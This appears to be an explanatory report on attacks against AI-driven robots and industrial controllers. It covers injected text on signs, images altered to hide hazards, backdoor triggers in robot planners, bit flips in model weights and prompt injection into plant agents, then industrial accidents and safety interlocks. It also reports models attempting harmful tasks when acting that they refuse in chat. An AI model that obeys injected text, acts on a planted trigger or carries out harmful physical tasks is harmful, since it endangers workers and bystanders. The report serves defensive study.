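*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for designing signs that make an AI model produce an output chosen by the attacker. A language model proposes wording, and the method keeps the text that most often succeeds across many images of a scene. It then adjusts the sign's colours and, in some tests, other aspects of its appearance. The researchers tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

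| Test | Attacker's goal | Success with GPT-4o | Success with InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone emergency landing, simulated images | Choose the unsafe roof | 72.75% | 66.43% |
| Driving decisions | Give the wrong driving command | 81.78% | 54.74% |
| Drone search for a police car | Pick the wrong car | 92.00% | 92.50% |
| Small real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | Proceed instead of stopping | 87.76% | 54.29% |
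| Small real vehicle, sign beside the obstacle | Proceed instead of stopping | 92.50% | 42.14% |

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for the landing test, so the figure probably changed between versions of the paper. Even without a sign, InternVL chose the unsafe roof in 15.5% of cases and ordered the real vehicle to proceed in 17.4%, compared with 0% and 4.28% for GPT-4o.

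The percentages in the table are rates of wrong outputs, not crashes. For the landing task, the researchers also ran a simulation in which the drone followed the model's decisions. It landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but when a sign was placed on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of the runs, even though the drone's altitude and angle kept changing.

The models often detected the danger. In one test with the real vehicle, GPT-4o described the vehicle blocking the way and the risk of a collision, but still gave the order to proceed because of the sign. A better camera or object detector would not have prevented this error. Better text recognition might even make it more likely, since Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better text recognition.

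The attacker in this study knew the robot's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model, and could test signs on the model beforehand. In the landing test with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded in 25.5% of cases, and optimising their appearance as well raised this to 72.75%. Both models in the study date from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

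Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) reports on an August 2026 study in which four researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design placed printed sheets in front of a robot arm's camera in 5,670 trials. They used three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Some sheets looked like ordinary signs, while others redefined the task, were worded as if they came from someone in authority, or directly contradicted the operator's orders. The models differed in how easily the sheets misled them. Some sheets of the last two kinds had high success rates.

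Text can also delay a robot without changing its decision. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each additional word takes time. Researchers at Michigan Technological University designed signs that provoke long reasoning. In their 2026 paper, *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, a printed sign about 1.9 m from the camera made one model take 4.74 times as long to respond and two others about twice as long. The largest slowdown, nearly sevenfold, occurred with a model closely related to the one the researchers had used to design the signs, according to Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up for over a minute*.

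The robot stood still during these tests, so they measured delay, not danger. The effect of a delay depends on what the robot does while the model decides. Suppose a cart moves at 0.5 m per second and its model normally takes two seconds to decide. If the cart keeps moving while the model decides, it travels 1 m before each decision, or about 4.7 m when the decision takes 4.74 times as long. If the cart stops and waits, the attack only delays it. A time limit on the model's reasoning, with a safe default action when time runs out, would largely solve the problem.

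Signs that change the decision are harder to defend against. Developers could filter text out of the images or train models to ignore it, but a robot that handles chemicals needs to read their labels. A filter would therefore have to separate useful labels from false orders, and it could still miss a false label that contains no order.

### Blurred and altered images

Changing the image itself can hide a hazard that the model would otherwise recognise. RoboCurve, an American company that evaluates robot safety, tested this in its RoboSpoof study. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each controlled a pair of robot arms using images from three cameras. The researchers gave them five dangerous tasks, including stabbing a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and mixing two hazardous chemicals.

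Each model was given each task 12 times each with the original images, blurred images and images that an AI tool had altered to look harmless. In the altered images, the doll became an apple and the chemicals had drink labels. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that, out of 300 trials with each kind of image, the models tried to carry out the dangerous task in 81 with the original images (27%), 263 with blurred ones (about 88%) and 291 with altered ones (97%).

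The result for altered images is the least surprising, since a person who saw an apple on a screen would also agree to push a knife into it. It shows that a model's ability to refuse harmful instructions offers no protection once an attacker controls the images it receives, just as a correct PLC program offers none when the level reading is false. But the attacker would need access to the cameras' data, and someone would still have to give the instruction.

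The blurred images are more worrying because blur can occur without an attacker. Arab 48 notes that the blur imitated an unclear camera lens, and lenses in factories get dirty. The models usually went ahead when they could not identify an object, instead of stopping as a cautious system would.

RoboCurve's earlier RoboHarm test, published in September 2026, used unaltered images and recorded both attempted and completed harmful tasks. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of its 97 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80. MolmoAct2, a robot-control model from the research institute Ai2, completed six of 71. The arm overheated in 25 of the 300 trials.

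Excluding the doll task, the OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted 158 of 160 dangerous tasks in RoboHarm, a far higher share than the 27% in RoboSpoof. The two tests used different sets of models. Arab 48 reports that the models in RoboSpoof were instructed not to carry out harmful tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

Models that refuse a dangerous request in conversation may carry it out when they control a robot. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlling an arm attempted all 15 hazardous tasks and completed four. The researchers attribute the 11 failures to the cheap arm and the model's lack of practice with it, not to caution. When they showed the model the same camera images before the first movement and asked whether it should proceed, it declined all 15 hazardous tasks and accepted all 15 harmless ones.

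A possible reason, judging by the model's notes, is that it focused on carrying out the task rather than on the harm. Of its 464 responses while controlling the arm, 95% mentioned grasping and only three mentioned the harm. Nearly all its cautious remarks were about the arm's movement, such as lifting the gripper so that a blade would not drag. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares seven models and reports a similar gap between how they behave in conversation and how they behave when controlling a robot.

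Asking the model a question before the robot first moves is therefore an easy and promising check, though 15 trials are too few to establish how often it fails. It would not help against RoboSpoof's altered images, because the model's answer would be based on those same images.

### Backdoors in robot planners

An attacker who can influence a model's training doesn't need to alter its images later. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in robot planners based on language models. They assumed that many robots share one large model on a central server, and that each robot adapts it to its own job with a small set of numbers called a soft prompt. The backdoor was in the soft prompt, so inspecting the large model would not reveal it.

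The attacker has to supply the soft prompt's training data or control its training. In most of the experiments, a tenth of the training examples contained a trigger word paired with a harmful plan. Across seven language models, including the trigger word in a request produced the complete harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of tests. Without it, the planners behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time.

Owners tend to notice a backdoor with many triggers. When the researchers used 10 trigger words chosen by older methods, other unusual words also set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method of choosing the words reduced this to 2.5%.

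These percentages describe written plans. The team also demonstrated the attack on a real robot arm mounted on a wheeled base, using a toy knife and a toy hand. After a request that contained the trigger, the robot put an apple on the chopping board, picked up the knife and aimed it at the hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often the attack succeeds.

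Models that produce movements directly, without a written plan that people could inspect, can also contain backdoors. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes one in a vision-language-action model, where hidden text triggers cause the kinds of failure the attacker chose.

The Binghamton group also developed a defence for planners, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model as a judge. The judge examines one action at a time while keeping a record of earlier actions and the state of relevant objects. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot put someone's medicine in it a few steps earlier.

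The researchers built a test set by inserting 91 kinds of harmful behaviour into ordinary household plans. Some of the models judging these plans missed many harmful ones when they assessed a whole plan at once. Microsoft's Phi-4 caught only 50.7% of the harmful plans and Mistral's Mixtral 53.2%. Checking step by step helped these models substantially, even when five or more harmless actions separated the harmful ones.

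The same step-by-step procedure made other judges worse. When xAI's Grok-3-mini assessed whole plans, it caught 95.5% of the harmful ones, and 92.9% of its alarms were correct. When it checked plans step by step, it still caught 94.6%, but only 68.9% of its alarms were correct, so almost one in three concerned a harmless plan. The model treated a robot's approach to a rubbish bin as suspicious before the robot had thrown anything away. A factory would probably switch off a judge that stopped its robots this often without cause.

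Speed is another limitation. PROTEA calls a language model twice for each safe action, once to judge it and once to update the record, so a plan with 20 safe actions needs 40 calls. This delay may be acceptable before a robot starts moving, but not within a fast control loop. PROTEA also depends on a trustworthy judge and an accurate description of the surroundings.

### Corrupted weights and altered robot controllers

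A trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and changing a few of them can ruin it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that store each weight in eight bits to save memory. The stored integer q lies between −128 and 127, and the computer multiplies it by a scale s to get the weight:

w = q × s.

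If q is 5 and s is 0.01, the weight is 0.05. Flipping the sign bit of q changes it from 5 to −123, and the weight becomes −1.23.

An attack called Rowhammer can flip bits in memory without anyone editing a file. A program reads the same row of memory cells so rapidly that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. An intruder could run such a program on a computer whose memory also holds the robot's model.

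Random bit flips did little harm. On one set of simulated tasks, a model with 300 random flips succeeded about as often as an unmodified one, which completed 88% of them. When the researchers used the network's mathematics to find the bits that most affected its movements, flipping three of them caused all 50 trials to fail. Each movement was only slightly wrong, but a task took about 200 movements and the errors accumulated. Flow-matching models were more resistant and failed completely only after about 100 to 300 flips.

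The team then tested a real arm that had to place a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with intact weights, 16 of 20 with 100 random changes to the weights, and none of 20 with 100 selected changes. The researchers altered the weights themselves, so the experiment did not show that an attacker could do so in a working robot. An attacker would also need to know the model's weights and have a few sample images.

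In all these trials, failure meant the robot did not complete its task. An arm that misses a bowl spoils work but may not hurt anyone. In a separate test of a more dangerous failure, the researchers used recorded images to choose three flips that reversed the gripper's command in 99% of steps while barely changing the arm's motion. A robot carrying a heavy part would drop it, though the researchers did not try this on a moving robot.

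Protecting a small part of a network can help. For one type of model, protecting the 3.1% of weights in one early layer kept the task success rate at 60% or more, even against 100 bit flips chosen to avoid that layer. The same approach failed on a flow-matching model because the attack succeeded by targeting unprotected weights instead. Checking every weight would cover both types but require more memory, roughly 0.9 GB for a model with 7 billion weights.

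An intruder with access to the robot's computer may not need to touch the AI model. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues demonstrated this on a standard industrial robot with no AI in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017). An intruder who reached the robot's controller through the network could change its control loop settings, calibration or program, and could also make the operator's display show a false state. A slightly wrong calibration would make the arm miss its mark by the same small distance every time, and products could leave the factory with unnoticed defects.

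AI models therefore add new ways to mislead a robot without removing the old ones. Signs and trigger words are notable because they require no access to the controller during the attack.

### Learned process controllers

A chemical plant's learned controller usually receives numbers instead of images, so the attacks on sensors and networks described earlier apply to it directly. Engineers can easily calculate the effect of a false level reading on the tank's PLC, because the PLC uses a single rule. They find it harder to predict what a false reading will do to a learned controller, which may combine dozens of readings in ways that nobody has written down.

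For small errors, the change in its output is approximately

Δu = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where each δ is the error in one reading and g is the controller's sensitivity to it. If an attacker can shift every reading by at most ε in either direction, the largest possible change is

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Suppose a controller uses 40 readings, and shifting any one of them by 1% of its range moves a valve by 0.5% of the valve's range. Shifting all 40 by 1%, each in the worst direction, moves the valve by 20% of its range. The tank's PLC uses only one reading, with a range of 10 m, so a 1% error makes the pump stop only 0.1 m too late.

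Few attackers would control all 40 readings and know every sensitivity, as the example assumes. But a controller might rely heavily on one sensor that its owner considers unimportant. If the tank's controller had learned to pump faster on cold days, a false air temperature would change the filling rate, even though the PLC's rule does not use temperature.

An attacker could also interfere with training. Such controllers usually learn in a simulator, because trial and error on a real plant would be dangerous. For example, a simulator might reward the controller for each cubic metre it stores and penalise it heavily for a spill. If someone changes the height of the simulated tank from the real 10 m to 12 m, the controller learns that a level of 11 m is safe. An engineer's typing error would have the same effect. These dangers follow from how such controllers work, but the examples are hypothetical.

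### Prompt injection into plant agents

Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The text can be on a sign in front of a robot's camera, or in a maintenance note, email or supplier's manual that an AI agent at an industrial plant reads.

Suppose the tank's owner lets an agent read the maintenance log and change the level at which the PLC stops the pump. An intruder who has taken over a contractor's account adds a note claiming that the level sensor reads 1.5 m too high. The agent compensates by raising the stopping level from 8 m to 9.5 m. The sensor is accurate, the PLC's program is intact and the agent had permission to make the change, but the pump now runs until the interlock trips at 9 m. If the agent could only recommend the change, an operator would make the decision and could check the sensor first.

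A false description of a robot's surroundings contains no command, so a filter for suspicious commands might let it through. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) tested these descriptions on robot planners. Altering the text that described the surroundings made simulated robots pick up a tomato instead of bread, or a cup instead of a book. The resulting plans were coherent and the robots completed them, so nothing in their behaviour indicated a fault.

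The researchers also tried the attack on a humanoid robot. They wrote the scene description by hand because the robot did not send images to its planner. The test confirmed that a false description can lead to a wrong physical action, but not that an attacker could insert one into a working robot. The experiments are only indirect evidence about industry because they involved household objects, and an agent in an industrial plant would have different instructions and permissions.

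Developers have no complete defence against prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it could probably never rule out such attacks, because language models can't reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

### What fences and force limits would change

A single success rate doesn't show the different ways a robot experiment can end. *LEASH* (2026), a safety test for robots, labels each trial as harm, safe success, or safe but incomplete. A robot that ignores an injected instruction and finishes its proper task is in a different category from one that freezes. This distinction matters in a factory because a frozen robot costs money, while a harmful one may injure somebody.

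Factories also have safeguards that laboratory tests often omit. Many industrial robots work behind fences with gates that stop the machine when opened. Robots that share a space with people usually have limits on speed and force. The table compares what researchers counted with what these safeguards could change.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Simulation or hardware | What fences or force limits would change |
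|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, vehicle tests | Wrong orders to proceed | Small real vehicle | A separate obstacle sensor could stop the vehicle; the order would still be wrong |
| RoboSpoof | Attempts at dangerous tasks | Real arms, edited images | A fence would keep people away from the knife, but would not stop a fire or toxic gas |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Harmful written plans | Text, plus a demonstration on a real arm | A fence would keep a real hand out of reach |
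| Gao and colleagues | Tasks not completed | Simulation and a real arm | Little, since the robot would still fail its task |
| *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* | Wrong choice of object | Simulation, plus a humanoid | Little, since moving the wrong object may take no unusual force |

The stabbing and cutting results depend most on the missing protection, because a person must be within reach of the tool to be injured. A force limit alone would not be enough, since a sharp blade can cut with little force. Mixing chemicals or putting a power bank in water takes only gentle, ordinary movements, and the danger can spread beyond the fence.

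The Oxford Martin School article *AI robots can go rogue* argues for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and for a physical emergency brake, neither of which would depend on the AI model. A brake is simplest for an arm bolted to the floor, whereas a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone, and some humanoids weigh almost 90 kg. According to 24 Kanal, the German company Neura Robotics is designing its robots to fold and sink to the ground instead of toppling if their joints fail.

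## How a wrong command breaks equipment and injures people

A robot arm holding a knife can injure someone with one wrong movement, but most false readings in a plant do no damage. A false reading causes damage only if the process is near a limit, the error lasts long enough to push the process past that limit, and no person or protective device intervenes first.

Suppose the tank's level reading freezes at 7 m. If the pump is off, nothing happens. If the pump is running but the reading recovers after 10 minutes, the true level is 7.6 m and the PLC still stops the pump at 8 m. If the reading stays frozen, the PLC misses its stop after 1,000 seconds and the interlock should act after 2,000. Without the interlock, the liquid reaches the rim after

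(10 m − 7 m) ÷ 0.001 m/s = 3,000 s,

or 50 minutes. Dividing the remaining margin by the rate of change gives a rough time to damage for any process that moves steadily towards a limit. A pump that filled the tank half as fast would give the operator twice as long.

### Where the destructive energy comes from

A false reading carries almost no energy, so the energy that causes the damage must come from the plant. Raising 50 litres of petrol to the tank's rim takes less than 4 kilojoules. Burning the same petrol releases about 1,600 megajoules, more than 400,000 times as much. Much industrial equipment is built to contain such energy or release it slowly, and a wrong command can release it too fast or in the wrong place.

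Overpressure breaks a vessel by stretching its wall. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress around the wall is

s = p × r ÷ w,

where p is the pressure inside, r the radius and w the thickness of the wall. A vessel with a radius of 1 m and a 10 mm wall has a stress of 100 megapascals at a pressure of 10 bar. If its steel starts to stretch permanently at 250 megapascals, the pressure has to reach 25 bar before the wall bulges. Corrosion that halves the wall's thickness also halves that pressure. A vessel full of gas is far more dangerous when it bursts than one full of water at the same pressure, because the compressed gas expands and hurls the fragments outwards.

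Equipment overheats when heat enters faster than it leaves. A 100-kilowatt heater warms two tonnes of uncooled water by about 0.7 °C per minute, so if the thermometer stuck at 60 °C and the heater stayed on, the water would boil in just under an hour. Heat weakens metal, ruins the insulation in motors and breaks down lubricating oil. Chemical reactors carry an extra danger because some reactions produce heat and run faster as they get hotter. By a common rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10 °C, so a reactor that is 30 °C too warm produces heat eight times as fast, while its cooling increases much more slowly. Past a certain point, the temperature keeps climbing even if someone corrects the reading.

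Overspeed can tear a rotor apart. The stress in the rotor grows with the square of its speed, so running it a third too fast, as Stuxnet did with the centrifuges at Natanz, raises the stress by 78%. Resonance can break a rotor at a lower speed, if each turn pushes it in time with its natural vibration. In a lightly damped machine, the vibration can grow to 50 times the deflection that a steady force of the same size would cause. This takes dozens of turns, so a machine usually survives passing quickly through that speed but may break if it stays there.

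### Aurora: a generator out of step with the grid

Electrical phase mismatch can break a machine much faster. In North America, the voltages of a generator and the grid rise and fall 60 times per second. A circuit breaker, which is a large switch, should connect the two only when their voltages rise and fall together. If they are out of step by an angle d, the voltage across the open breaker peaks at

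2 × V × sin(d ÷ 2),

where V is the peak voltage on each side. This is zero when the two are in step, V at 60° and 2V at 180°. When the breaker closes, the mismatch drives a large current through the generator, which wrenches the heavy rotor towards the grid's rhythm. An error of 60° corresponds to less than 3 milliseconds.

Idaho National Laboratory tried this on a real generator in 2007, in what became known as the Aurora test. According to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, the testers opened the breaker and closed it out of step several times, until the mechanical stress damaged the generator. The generator weighed 27 tons and the test lasted three minutes, according to government documents cited in Waltman's *Aurora*. The tank would take almost 17 times as long as the test to overflow after its reading froze at 7 m.

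A 5,000-horsepower diesel engine drove the generator at 1,800 revolutions per minute. The generator was rated at 3.8 megavolt-amperes, which its manufacturer had lowered to 2.8 for severe duty. According to Control Global, the engine seized, the coupling between the engine and generator broke, and the laboratory scrapped the whole unit.

The generator had its normal protection, including vibration sensors and a relay that checks whether the voltages are in step. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* explains that the damage occurs before existing protective relays can operate. These relays tolerate brief variations to avoid disconnecting generators needlessly. An operator who knew about the test saw no effect on the grid until the generator was beyond repair.

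Accounts differ on how the testers broke the rotor. Gizmodo attributes the destruction to 21 lines of malicious code, while Control Global reports that the person who designed and ran the test said nobody had added software to the relay. The difference matters for defending a network, but either way, the rotor broke because the breaker closed at the wrong moment.

The same thing can happen by accident. Energy Central's *Catastrophic Generation Event Analysis* describes a generator breaker that closed out of phase during testing because a relay-monitoring device had shorted. Control Global says engineers used to call such an event a "million-dollar mistake". The laboratory's test is therefore good evidence that a mistimed breaker can destroy a generator. It is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could do so, because the laboratory controlled the site and spent almost a year planning.

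### The compressors at an Israeli food plant

In May 2026, intruders destroyed three compressors at an Israeli food plant. A refrigeration compressor squeezes gas, and halving a gas's volume at constant temperature only doubles its pressure. Liquids are much harder to compress; reducing water's volume by 1% takes about 220 bar. Liquid carbon dioxide compresses more easily than water, but a compressor built for gas can still break when liquid enters it.

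Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that intruders reprogrammed a plant's refrigeration controllers and that liquid carbon dioxide reached the compressors. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, no malware ran on the controllers, so the intruders used the equipment's ordinary functions to do the damage. Relief valves opened and vented carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, which keeps pipes and vessels from bursting but can't keep liquid out of a compressor.

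Engineers restored an older refrigeration system at the plant the same night, because the intruders had changed only its settings. On the newer system, they had to trace every wire in the electrical panel and rebuild the controller's configuration, which took days. The replacement compressors did not match the originals, so the engineers also had to rework the system around them. Production stopped for over a week.

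Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that few attackers had the necessary knowledge of the process. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but an attacker also has to know what conditions would destroy a compressor. The article contrasts the food plant with ZionSiphon, malware written to sabotage Israeli water plants, which deleted itself because of a coding error and contained no working function to raise the chlorine level.

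In KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026), Omri Segev Moyal gives a somewhat different account. He heads Profero, the Israeli firm that investigated the attack. He says the intruders first tried simple changes, then sent the system one configuration after another until a compressor failed. He thinks they worked too fast to be human and gives AI part of the credit. If he is right, trial and error partly made up for the knowledge they lacked. However, an ordinary script can also try many settings quickly, so speed alone is weak evidence of AI.

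Moyal also says the compressors "got overused", while Kaspersky blames the liquid. Both explanations could be true. All the accounts rely on Profero's investigation, and Profero has not named the plant, so outsiders can do little to verify them.

### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and hours to spare

A tank can overflow without any violent force on the equipment. In December 2005, a large overflow occurred at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, with no attacker involved. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an official account by Britain's safety and environment regulators, describes how a 6-million-litre tank was filling with petrol overnight. At 03:05 its level gauge stuck, so the reading on the screen stopped rising while the petrol kept rising.

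Three alarms relied on the same gauge, so none of them sounded. A separate high-level switch should have shut the incoming pipelines, but it did not work because the installers had left off a padlock that held its test lever in place. They thought it was there to prevent tampering. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. The vapour spread to a diameter of about 360 m in the still air and exploded just after 06:01, probably when a fire pump started and made a spark.

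Over 250,000 litres had escaped by then, at roughly 170 litres per second. The explosion injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days, and fuel and firefighting foam polluted the groundwater.

The supervisors had two and a half hours between the frozen reading and the spill, but they used the alarms to control filling. The window for this tank was near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen. They also had no direct reading of the flow from the pipeline and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 m³ per hour shortly before the explosion. Nobody had ever connected the emergency stop button shown on the screen.

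The inflow check described earlier for the hypothetical tank could have exposed the fault. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

An aircraft's crew has much less time to react. A small vane on the side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle appeared too large. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

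On 29 October 2018, one angle-of-attack vane on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21° too high. MCAS, the aircraft's automatic trim software, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people. Indonesian investigators traced the error to a badly calibrated replacement sensor. They also faulted the design of MCAS and the lack of information about it in the pilots' manuals and training.

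On 10 March 2019, a false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed about six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault in the sensor, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit it.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare readings from both vanes and limited how often it could act.

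### Time to damage and time to respond

People need time to notice an abnormal reading, work out what it means, decide what to do and act. The equipment then takes time to respond. At Buncefield, the valves might have taken several minutes to close even if the stop button had worked.

| Case | Time available before the damage | What people could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tank, reading frozen at 7 m | 50 minutes | A constant level while the pump runs |
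| Buncefield | 2 hours 32 minutes to the spill, then 24 minutes to the explosion | A constant level during a delivery; later, a white cloud |
| Lion Air Flight 610 | About 12 minutes from take-off | The nose dropping repeatedly, and instruments that disagreed |
| Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 | About 6 minutes from take-off | The same signs |
| Aurora test | At most 3 minutes | No effect on the grid until the generator broke |

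When damage develops slowly, people can prevent it only if someone is monitoring the equipment. In November 2026, attackers raised the temperature of supermarket freezers in several European countries. The sales manager of one Stockholm shop said in Reuters' *Cyberattacks hit supermarket fridges across Europe, causing food losses* that all its freezers had reached 50 °C. Food warms slowly enough for a person to save it, but Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack on supermarket fridges across 6 European countries, freezers reach 50°C* reports that the attack began at about 2 a.m. and the staff first noticed it at 5:30.

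Even an attentive operator reacts too slowly to protect a generator that is connected to the grid out of step. Only a device that keeps the breaker from closing, or that acts within a fraction of a second, can help.

### What accidents can tell us about attacks

The Buncefield explosion and the 737 MAX crashes show that a wrong reading can destroy equipment and kill people even when the controller follows its program. They also show how people respond to a misleading display, which is hard to learn from a simulation. The physical effects are the same whether a gauge sticks or an intruder freezes its reading.

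These accidents are little evidence of how likely an attack is, because a broken vane or a stuck gauge doesn't show that an intruder could have falsified its reading. Famous accidents also make sensor faults seem more dangerous than they usually are. The gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times in just over three months, and staff sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. The disaster required a stuck gauge, a long delivery and an inoperable switch on the same night.

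An attacker doesn't have to wait for such a coincidence and, unlike a stuck gauge, can respond to the defenders. At the Israeli food plant, the intruders changed the central controller's login details, locking out the engineers who could have repaired it.

### How people come to harm

Damaged equipment injures people most directly by releasing energy or toxic material. At Buncefield, the number of injuries depended on how many people were near the vapour cloud when it ignited. A toxic release can harm people without a fire. Carbon dioxide, for example, is heavier than air and collects in low or closed rooms, where a 10% concentration can make a person unconscious within minutes. The food plant's valves vented the gas outdoors, and neither Kaspersky nor Cooling Post reports any injuries.

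A machine can also injure someone without breaking. The energy of a moving part is

E = ½ × m × v²,

so a 100 kg part moving at 2 m per second carries 200 joules, about as much as a 20 kg weight that has fallen 1 m. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy. A slow machine is still dangerous if it traps someone against a wall, because its motor keeps pushing. A false status can be as harmful as a false movement: a technician may reach into a press because the display shows that it has stopped. Maintenance staff therefore lock the power supply off by hand before they reach in, so that no command over the network can start the machine.

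Contaminated products can harm people far from the plant. Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks* describes a poultry plant where, according to court documents, a former technician of a cleaning company changed the levels of two sanitising chemicals in August 2023. He also disabled safety alarms and redirected the emails that would have warned staff. The chemicals are used to clean poultry and are hazardous at the wrong dose. Control Global calls the case a potential crisis and reports no poisonings.

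The supermarkets that found their freezers at 50 °C could tell they had to throw the food away. A freezer that warms up for a few hours and cools down again before the staff arrive would be more dangerous, because bacteria could have multiplied in food that looks frozen and normal. Heat damage to medicines may be even harder to notice, since some lose their effect without any visible change. Josh Corman, a former CISA official, told KJZZ that future attacks could target temperature-sensitive drugs and laboratory materials. There is usually time to recall contaminated products, provided the maker discovers the contamination and knows which batches it affected.

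People can also be harmed when a plant stops supplying something they depend on. On 29 December 2025, attackers shut down a steam turbine at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* credits the operators' prompt response with limiting the effect. In Ukraine, an attack in early 2024 cut heating to more than 600 apartment buildings, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

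How fast such an interruption becomes dangerous depends on the weather and the buildings. A building without heating cools roughly according to

T(t) = T_out + (T₀ − T_out) × e^(−t/τ),

where T₀ is the temperature inside at the start, T_out the temperature outside, and τ a time that is longer for heavy, well-insulated buildings. If τ is 60 hours and the temperature outside is −10 °C, a flat at 20 °C cools to about 15 °C after 12 hours and 10 °C after 24. A healthy adult can put on a coat or stay with friends. A baby or a bedridden patient depends on someone else to do something before the flat gets that cold.

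## Safety interlocks, and attacks that reach them

Engineers expect sensors, controllers and people to fail now and then, so they put several layers of protection between a wrong command and an injury. Each layer should work even if all the earlier ones have failed. The hypothetical tank already has a PLC and an interlock, and its owner could add an alarm, an overflow pipe and a wall.

| Layer | At the tank | When it acts | What can defeat it |
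|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | The PLC stops the pump | At 8 m | A false level reading |
| Alarm and operator | An alarm sounds and the operator stops the pump | At 8.5 m, for example, 500 seconds after the missed stop | An empty control room, or an alarm that uses the same false reading |
| Safety instrumented system | The interlock cuts off the pump | At 9 m, 1,000 seconds after the missed stop | A fault in its own sensor, logic or switch |
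| Mechanical relief | A pipe carries excess liquid to a spare tank | Just below the rim | A blocked pipe or a full spare tank |
| Containment | A wall around the tank holds the spilled liquid | Once liquid runs over the rim | A crack in the wall, or a spark that ignites the vapour |

The later a layer acts, the worse the consequences for the owner. The PLC ends a fill normally, the interlock interrupts a delivery, and the wall contains a spill of flammable liquid that the owner must then clean up. At 50 litres per second, a spill would take nearly three hours to fill a walled area that holds 500 m³.

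The tank's interlock is a very small safety instrumented system, with one sensor, one piece of logic and one switch. A refinery may need dozens of sensors and several safety controllers, which are industrial computers much like PLCs but with spare processors and extensive self-checks. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) explains that designers also plan how these controllers will fail, so that the worst case is known in advance.

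### How often an interlock fails when the process needs it

An interlock does nothing for most of its life, so a fault can stay hidden until the day the liquid reaches 9 m. Engineers therefore estimate its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it will not act when the process needs it. Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate λ, and technicians test the interlock and repair any fault every T hours. The chance of a hidden fault is close to zero just after a test and grows to about λT just before the next one. On average it is

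PFD ≈ λT ÷ 2.

If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (one failure in about 57 years) and technicians test once a year (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.009, so the interlock would fail on roughly one demand in 114. Testing twice a year would halve the PFD.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) group these probabilities. For an interlock that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means a PFD between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. The tank's interlock falls just inside the SIL 2 range. The owner also has to show that engineers designed and checked the interlock carefully, because the PFD does not account for programming mistakes, which are not random failures.

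Adding channels lowers the PFD. Suppose the owner installs three, each with its own sensor, and the pump stops when at least two of them call for it. This is two-out-of-three voting. It fails if two channels break down separately, or if one cause disables all three, as when a technician calibrates every sensor wrongly. If such common causes account for a share β of failures, then

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT ÷ 2.

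With β at 5%, the two terms are about 0.00028 and 0.00044, for a total of roughly 0.0007. This is about one-twelfth of the figure for one channel and within the SIL 3 range. Common-cause failures are one in 20 of all failures but make up more than half of the remaining risk.

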